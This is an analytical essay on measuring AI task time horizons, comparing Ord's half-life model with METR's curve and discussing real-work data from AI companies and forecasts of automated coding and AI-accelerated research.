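Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, which is why Ord calls *h* a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

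The table compares Ord's model with METR's curve for a system with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes.

| | Half-life model | METR's curve with *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 18 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Success at 4-hour tasks | 25% | 33% |
| Success at 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

The two models differ most on long tasks because the risk of failure falls during a task under METR's curve but stays constant in Ord's model. In Ord's model, the system has a 0.58% chance of failing in each minute. Under METR's curve, a system that has not failed after *t* minutes has a risk of 1/(*h* + *t*) per minute, which is 0.83% at the start, half that after two hours and a fifth of it after eight.

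Ord suggests that a constant risk would arise if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them ruined the whole. That would also mean that AI agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes. If that is the cause, reaching 99% reliability is mostly a matter of waiting for the 50% horizon to grow. The 99% horizon will match today's 50% horizon once the 50% horizon has grown 69-fold, or 6.1 doublings. That would take about three and a half years at seven months per doubling, or two years at four months.

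Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, better for some models and worse for others. He prefers his own because it is simpler, with one number to estimate for each model instead of two. But he compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test.

Newer data count against the strict version of his half-life model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November on how the company's researchers use AI, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%. The agents completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, so the model predicts 5% for the longer ones. They completed 13%. METR's curve can match these results because its slope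 is adjustable.

Ord anticipated one explanation: some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of eight hours. Each group follows Ord's model exactly, but together they have a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 37 minutes, a ratio of 3.9 instead of the 3.1 that a single half-life would give. The easier tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths, so the average success rate falls more slowly there than it would with a single half-life. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On most of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run, so tasks of about the same length must have carried very different risks.

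Human success also falls more slowly than a constant risk would imply. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant risk predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6%, apparently because he halved the success rate each time the length doubled instead of squaring it.) People may be better than AI at repairing earlier mistakes, but the baseliners also differed in skill. Mixing strong and weak performers flattens the curve just as mixing safe and risky tasks does. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that people and AI fail in different ways.

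### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for work outside its own task suite, without running new experiments. For some benchmarks it had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks and found the horizon that would produce that score.

| Field | 50% horizon of the best systems, early 2025 | Growth |
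|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

Visual computer use means operating ordinary programs and websites, for example by looking at the screen and clicking. Poor mouse control may account for much of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of such tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But AI also did badly on WebArena, where it could read the underlying structure of web pages, so poor mouse control can't be the whole explanation.

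The size of the gap is very uncertain, because METR had to assume a slope for OSWorld and had no second benchmark of the same kind to check it against. The gap may also have closed since, because Epoch expected in 2025 that models would be close to saturating OSWorld by the end of that year.

A large gap between fields needn't mean a long delay. A 50-fold difference is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months each. METR likewise put visual computer use about two years behind. Self-driving is different because it improves more slowly. In a year, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half, so the ratio between them grows more than fivefold. AI would fall further behind in driving than in software even while it improved at both.

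These differences make it hard to use METR's figure to rate a system as a *t*-AGI, because Ngo's definition covers "most cognitive tasks". Epoch cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is only a fraction of those. A system could therefore do every programming task and still not qualify as a *t*-AGI. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and that its benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

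METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is some evidence that the trend will spread to other fields, but researchers tend to build benchmarks for things they expect AI to learn soon. A field in which AI was making no progress would be less likely to have a benchmark with several years of published scores.

### Emails and missing context

When the best models had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, since most take far less than an hour. The problem was missing context rather than bad writing. Epoch's writer went through some recent messages and listed what an AI would have needed to know to answer them. The reply to an email about a possible job depended on whether the writer was interested and when they were free. Another email followed up on a conversation the AI had no record of. Someone else wanted advice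 about Epoch's kind of research, and answering them required knowing what it was like to work there.

Some of this is easy to fix, for instance by giving the AI access to a calendar. But telling it what people said in the corridor would require recording them, which raises privacy and security problems.

The time such an email takes depends on who answers it, as with the fixes to METR's code. The recipient may need only three minutes to reply because they were part of the conversation, while a capable stranger might never find out what it was about.

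Context also explains why mastering very short tasks isn't enough for an AI to do everything. People could in principle split any project into one-second pieces, but someone would have to work out the pieces, tell whoever did each one what they needed to know about the others, and find the faulty piece when the project failed. For this reason, Epoch calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task could do everything, and suggests measuring how much context people need for tasks of different lengths.

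### Messy tasks

In his critique, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are tidier than real ones. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. None involves working with or against other AI agents, few require the system to be careful with a limited resource, and few penalize a mistake heavily.

Messiness could have a large effect on the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rate dropped by eight percentage points for each additional kind of messiness. For a task at a system's 50% horizon, with *β* at 1, that drop is equivalent to making the task about 38% longer. If the drops simply added up, five additional kinds would lower the success rate from 50% to 10%, the same as making the task nine times as long. Real effects may not add up so neatly, but many ordinary jobs could easily have five more kinds of messiness than METR's tasks.

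Messiness didn't seem to slow progress, however. When the researchers split the tasks into messier and tidier halves, AI improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is good evidence that AI wasn't improving only at the tidiest tasks, but it is weaker evidence about jobs messier than anything in the suite. In March 2025, when models could already do many hour-long programming tasks, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that they couldn't reliably handle fairly low-skilled office work such as remote executive assistance.

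### Tasks that require judgement

METR's report of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks whose answers a program couldn't simply check. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

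The result about test design is striking because running an AI evaluation is mostly programming, which is what the models do best. The same generation of models can finish programming tasks that take people about a week. But designing a good evaluation also requires knowing which questions are worth asking and how a test might mislead. How poorly the result reflects on AI depends on how often a human researcher's proposal would have passed. Researchers reject many of each other's ideas, and METR's staff are probably demanding judges of work in their own field.

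A likely reason for the gap is that developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can score. Training them to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

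The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. But it isn't obvious how METR could include such tasks in a time horizon, because it would need to know how long each one takes a human and set a pass mark for it. If the task were to design an evaluation, the pass mark would depend on the judges' taste, and two experts might need very different amounts of time to satisfy the same judge.

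### Real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how their own staff use AI, which gives some idea of how well it does ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that these data make METR's chart look badly misleading. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that combine METR's results with Epoch's capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which would put OpenAI's 80% horizon at almost nine hours.

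Naam's figure for Google comes from a chart released with the company's Gemini 4 Argon model, and it covers only one period. He adjusted OpenAI's results upwards because researchers sometimes give an AI ambiguous or impossible tasks and its tools sometimes break. Such an adjustment is reasonable, because if 15% of tasks were bound to fail whatever their length, a system would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short.

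The success rates that OpenAI published in November support Naam's figure. If tasks of two to four hours typically take 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours take 5.7, fitting METR's formula to the October success rates of 46% and 35% gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This is only a rough check, because it uses two data points and extrapolates to much shorter tasks.

The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is only slightly slower than on METR's recent tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's observation that it has grown much more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. But this is also what we would expect from METR's warning, since most of the improvement was on long tasks and the curve became flatter. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence that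 AI falls well short of METR's figures on real work than that progress on real work is slow.

OpenAI's figures also depend on its own judgements about the tasks. According to an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to decide whether each task had succeeded, grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. In the November report, OpenAI describes its agents as completing tasks on their own.

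Part of the 33-fold gap that Naam found comes from comparing different people. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably describe researchers who know theirs well. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold from this and points out that the gap is much larger. But METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and dividing 33 by those figures leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold. Messier instructions could plausibly account for the remainder, and so could an error in the benchmark-based estimate, which nobody measured directly.

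Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. It reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The success rates would understate the models' progress if researchers had started to delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they had learned to avoid tasks that AI does badly.

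Epoch tried a more controlled comparison by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is stricter than METR's, which requires a model to reach a pass mark only half the time. Work at a research organisation also probably involves a lot of judgement and context.

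METR doesn't dispute most of this. In its January note, it says that a 50% horizon of a certain length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To find out how much time AI saves, METR would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking what it produces.

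In its comparison of fields, METR said it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. If AI's horizon on real work is always a twentieth of its horizon on METR's tasks, it is 4.3 doublings behind, or about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months. If the horizon on real work doubles only half as often, the delay grows every year.

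## Very long tasks and forecasts of when AI reaches them

Ngo expects a 1-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. If he is right, a forecast of when AI will master year-long tasks is also roughly a forecast of when it will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work.

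### Splitting a long project into parts

A reader of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* objected that gaining expertise, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon, takes longer than a year. This kind of work is hard to split between people. If twelve students each studied a different month of a medical course, together they still couldn't do a doctor's job, because the later months build on what the same person learned in the earlier ones.

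AI can avoid the problem for existing professions, since developers can train it on what people in those professions already know. The reader was more concerned with professions that don't exist yet. If AI could do every current job but couldn't learn a new one, people would still have a role in the economy as new kinds of work appeared. Ngo's scale only partly covers this. A 1-month AGI has to become proficient in new fields, but proficiency after a month is much less than a surgeon's expertise.

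Byrnes gave a reason to doubt that written notes can replace years of learning. He thinks a model can do things with knowledge from its training that it can't do with knowledge it has only read in its instructions. He argued that nothing GPT-2 could read would turn it into GPT-3. If he is right, a series of workers who pass notes to each other will lack something that one person would gain by working on the project from start to finish.

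The fixes to METR's code give a rough idea of what missing context costs. On each of the four shared tasks, the outside contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers. Newcomers seem to have paid something like a fixed cost to get to know the code. If a project would take one person *W* hours, and *n* newcomers each need *c* hours to catch up before doing their part, the total is

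*W* + *nc*.

If a project takes 2,000 hours and *c* is 80 minutes, splitting it into one-hour parts adds about 2,700 hours, while splitting it into one-week parts adds only 67. This helps Ngo's argument, which requires splitting only projects longer than a year. But *c* is probably much larger for a big project than for a small fix. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that getting a new employee up to speed can take from a few weeks to more than a year. If *c* were 200 hours, the one-week parts would add 10,000 hours. An AI can read much faster than a person, but the AI models in METR's experiment had trouble with the wider context of the code.

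Splitting a project also creates more places where it can fail. If an AI succeeds at half of all month-long parts, its chance of getting all twelve parts of a year-long project right the first time is 1 in 4,096. But if someone can reliably tell which parts failed, the AI needs only two attempts per part on average, or 24 in total. Splitting should therefore work well for a mathematical proof, where a reader can check each step. It should work much less well for a research programme, where a bad decision in the second month may not show until the tenth.

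It is unclear what it would mean for an AI to be able to do a three-year task. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon, METR points out that most projects lasting months involve other people, while all of its tasks are self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or entirely alone. METR's measurements can't show which, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

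### Would AGI have an infinite time horizon?

Kwa and colleagues argue that the time horizon has no upper limit. If an AGI succeeds at least half the time at every task human experts can do, its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task, so its 50% horizon is infinite. An infinite horizon wouldn't make the AGI all-powerful, because it means only that no task is too long for it.

A horizon that doubles at a steady rate can't become infinite, since H(0) × 2^(*m*/*D*) is a finite number for every *m*. If such an AGI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. One way this could happen is for each doubling to take a fixed fraction *k* of the time that the previous one took. If the next doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

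*D*(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1)) = *D*(1 − *k*^*n*)/(1 − *k*).

When *k* is below 1, this total never exceeds *D*/(1 − *k*), however many doublings there are. With *D* at 3.6 months and *k* at 0.9, the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. With *k* at 0.99, it would take 30 years.

The premise of this argument is that AGI will arrive, and the conclusion is that the trend must accelerate by then. The argument includes no date for AGI and no reason for the acceleration, so it is not evidence that AGI is near. Someone who used to think a one-year horizon was enough for AGI, and now accepts that AGI requires an infinite one, should if anything expect AGI later.

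The argument also sets too high a standard for AGI. METR's human times count only successful attempts, which makes little sense for tasks that most people would never finish. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so METR's method would count the proof as a seven-year task, even though many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. If an AI failed to prove an equally hard conjecture, it would be odd to say that it couldn't do something people can do in seven years.

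Suppose ten mathematicians work on a problem. One proves it after seven years, and the other nine give up after ten. METR's method gives a task time of seven years, but the group worked for a total of 97 years to produce one proof. If the chance of success is the same in every year of work, the best estimate of the average time a mathematician would need is 97 years. An AI exactly as good as these mathematicians would solve about one such problem in ten within a decade, far short of a 50% success rate.

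An AGI that only matches experts could therefore have a finite horizon, as METR's baseliners did. An AI that succeeded at half of the tasks that take ten years for people who succeed at them would probably be better than most experts. Some finite horizon may well be enough for AGI, but nobody knows how long it would have to be.

### Choosing the task length that counts

To get a date from a rising trend, a forecaster has to choose a target task length, which brings back a threshold even though the measure is graded. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, for two reasons. Ngo's one-month tasks include founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context on the job as an employee does. These are sensible reasons for choosing a long task, but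 they don't favor one month over three. The forecast also covers only software tasks, so it isn't a forecast of a 1-month AGI.

A 2025 forecast gave mid-2029 as its central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the forecast date would be 2027 or even late 2026.

If the horizon is *H* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a task length *L* after

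*D* × log₂(*L*/*H*)

months. The table applies this to two starting points. One is the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. (Its later figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a minimum.) The other is the working week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
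| 12 hours, February 2026 | 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months (The Information) | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Starting from 40-hour tasks, AI would reach tasks that take a work month in about 7 months and tasks that take a work year in about 20. A work year is twelve times as long as a work month, but AI would reach it only 13 months later because that takes 3.6 more doublings.

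The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. That would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

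These calculations treat every doubling as equally hard, but Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that some are harder than others. The study reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

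Some of the growth since GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, was therefore easier than it looked. But this doesn't explain the fast growth after early 2025, when the best horizons had already reached about an hour. METR says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper, or one doubling every 3.5 months. No one knows how difficulty changes beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

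The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 months to 7 during 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for this, and they couldn't keep doing so for long once it was a large share of their total. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November suggests that the slowdown hadn't yet begun.

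A forecaster also has to choose a success rate. OpenAI's figures for its researchers' real tasks imply that the 50% horizon would reach a work month in mid-2029 if it kept growing as it did from March to October 2026. The 80% horizon would take another 18 years to get there. Neither date is reliable, because each comes from two rough estimates, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of METR's curve. But the slow growth at 80% is a large part of the case Naam makes against such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

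### Ngo's steady growth and Kokotajlo's acceleration

In the discussion below his 2023 essay, Ngo guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which is a doubling every 5.4 months. He expected AI to need another six or seven years to get from 1-second AGI to staying coherent over several days. He called this answer "very haphazard" and said someone could probably persuade him to double or halve the rate.

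Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought an AI that had become really good at all 2,000-second (about 33-minute) tasks would need only a little more training to do much longer ones. He also thought such an AI could do a large part of AI research, which would speed up the next improvement. His median forecast was that AI would reach 2,000 seconds in 2026 and 10,000 seconds less than a year later. At Ngo's rate, AI would reach 2,000 seconds in about 2028.

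On METR's tasks, the longest horizon passed 33 minutes with o1 in late 2024, earlier than either of them expected. It grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ngo's rate would have given about 90-fold growth over that period, so the horizon grew faster than he guessed but within the range he allowed.

This is a loose comparison, because both men were forecasting *t*-AGI, a much stricter standard than METR's. Ngo judged the systems of spring 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, while METR later gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, about 200 times as long for the same generation of AI. Kokotajlo also specified that his numbers referred to "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of a given length. AI research was nowhere near automated in late 2024, but this doesn't refute him, since o1 was very far from meeting that standard.

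METR's figures support Kokotajlo's view that growth would accelerate, since horizons have doubled about twice as fast among models since 2024 as over the whole period from 2019. But a single speed-up around 2024, when developers began training models more heavily to carry out long series of actions, would explain the figures about as well as continued acceleration would. The November figures showed no further speed-up. Kokotajlo warned in 2023 that his forecast and Ngo's would hardly differ until it was "pretty much too late".

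### The AI Futures model

Kokotajlo now works on such forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones, including an "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

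The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate when this would happen, so the forecasters had to decide what horizon would be long enough and whether later doublings would be easier or harder than earlier ones. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa reports that the second choice alone can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

The formula with *k* shows how one setting can matter so much. The model's setting has a similar effect to *k*, although it applies to the computing power and efficiency that a doubling requires rather than to calendar time. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon whose next doubling takes 3.6 months.

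| Each doubling takes | Time to reach one work year | Time to reach 1,000 work years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (*k* = 0.9) | 16 months | 29 months |
| The same time (*k* = 1) | 20 months | 56 months |
| 10% more time (*k* = 1.1) | 26 months | 123 months |

The choice of *k* changes the forecast date for tasks of one work year by ten months, and for tasks of a thousand work years by almost eight years. A forecaster who thinks full automation needs only a year-long horizon can nearly ignore this choice, but one who thinks it needs a far longer horizon has to guess *k* from very little data.

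AI Futures Project accepted most of this criticism in an August 2026 update. It said nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is software engineers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the forecasters assume the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

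Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, as in the full model, delays the date by less than four months, so the exact threshold matters much less.

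The current uplift is harder to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4 in April. With his other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives one in autumn 2027. METR thought its study understated the uplift because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's employees may well have overstated it.

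In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures of 70% and nearly 90%. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown wouldn't be evidence against them.

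The project also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the same people hadn't chosen the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have been biased towards their existing views.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a simpler model, built by Kwa, that leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks in AI research in negligible time and people do the rest, research runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. His median forecast is that *f* will reach 99% in 2032.

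In this model, *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa had to choose a threshold too. The choice matters, because research would run ten times as fast at 99% as at 90%. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date, since he spent only about 15 hours on the work and based the inputs on educated guesses.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In most of these forecasts, AI speeds up its own development at some point. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once the best horizons reached tens of hours. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that a horizon of about six months would be enough to double the pace of research inside AI companies.

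The doubling may have come much sooner. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a November 2026 METR study of Anthropic's internal data, published when the best reported horizons were about a week. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times.

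METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the speed-up. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Taken literally, that estimate means Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. On the other hand, METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released, which could explain why the published time horizons don't show a similar acceleration.

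If horizons did start to grow twice as fast, AI would get from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a work year in 10 months instead of 20. Growth would still be exponential. It would become faster than exponential only if each improvement in AI kept shortening the time to the next one.

Limits on computing power could prevent that. Kwa and colleagues estimated that training the leading models of 2025 took at least 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2 in 2019, and they doubted that the amount could grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years. METR's study of Anthropic found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has no confidence in that conclusion.
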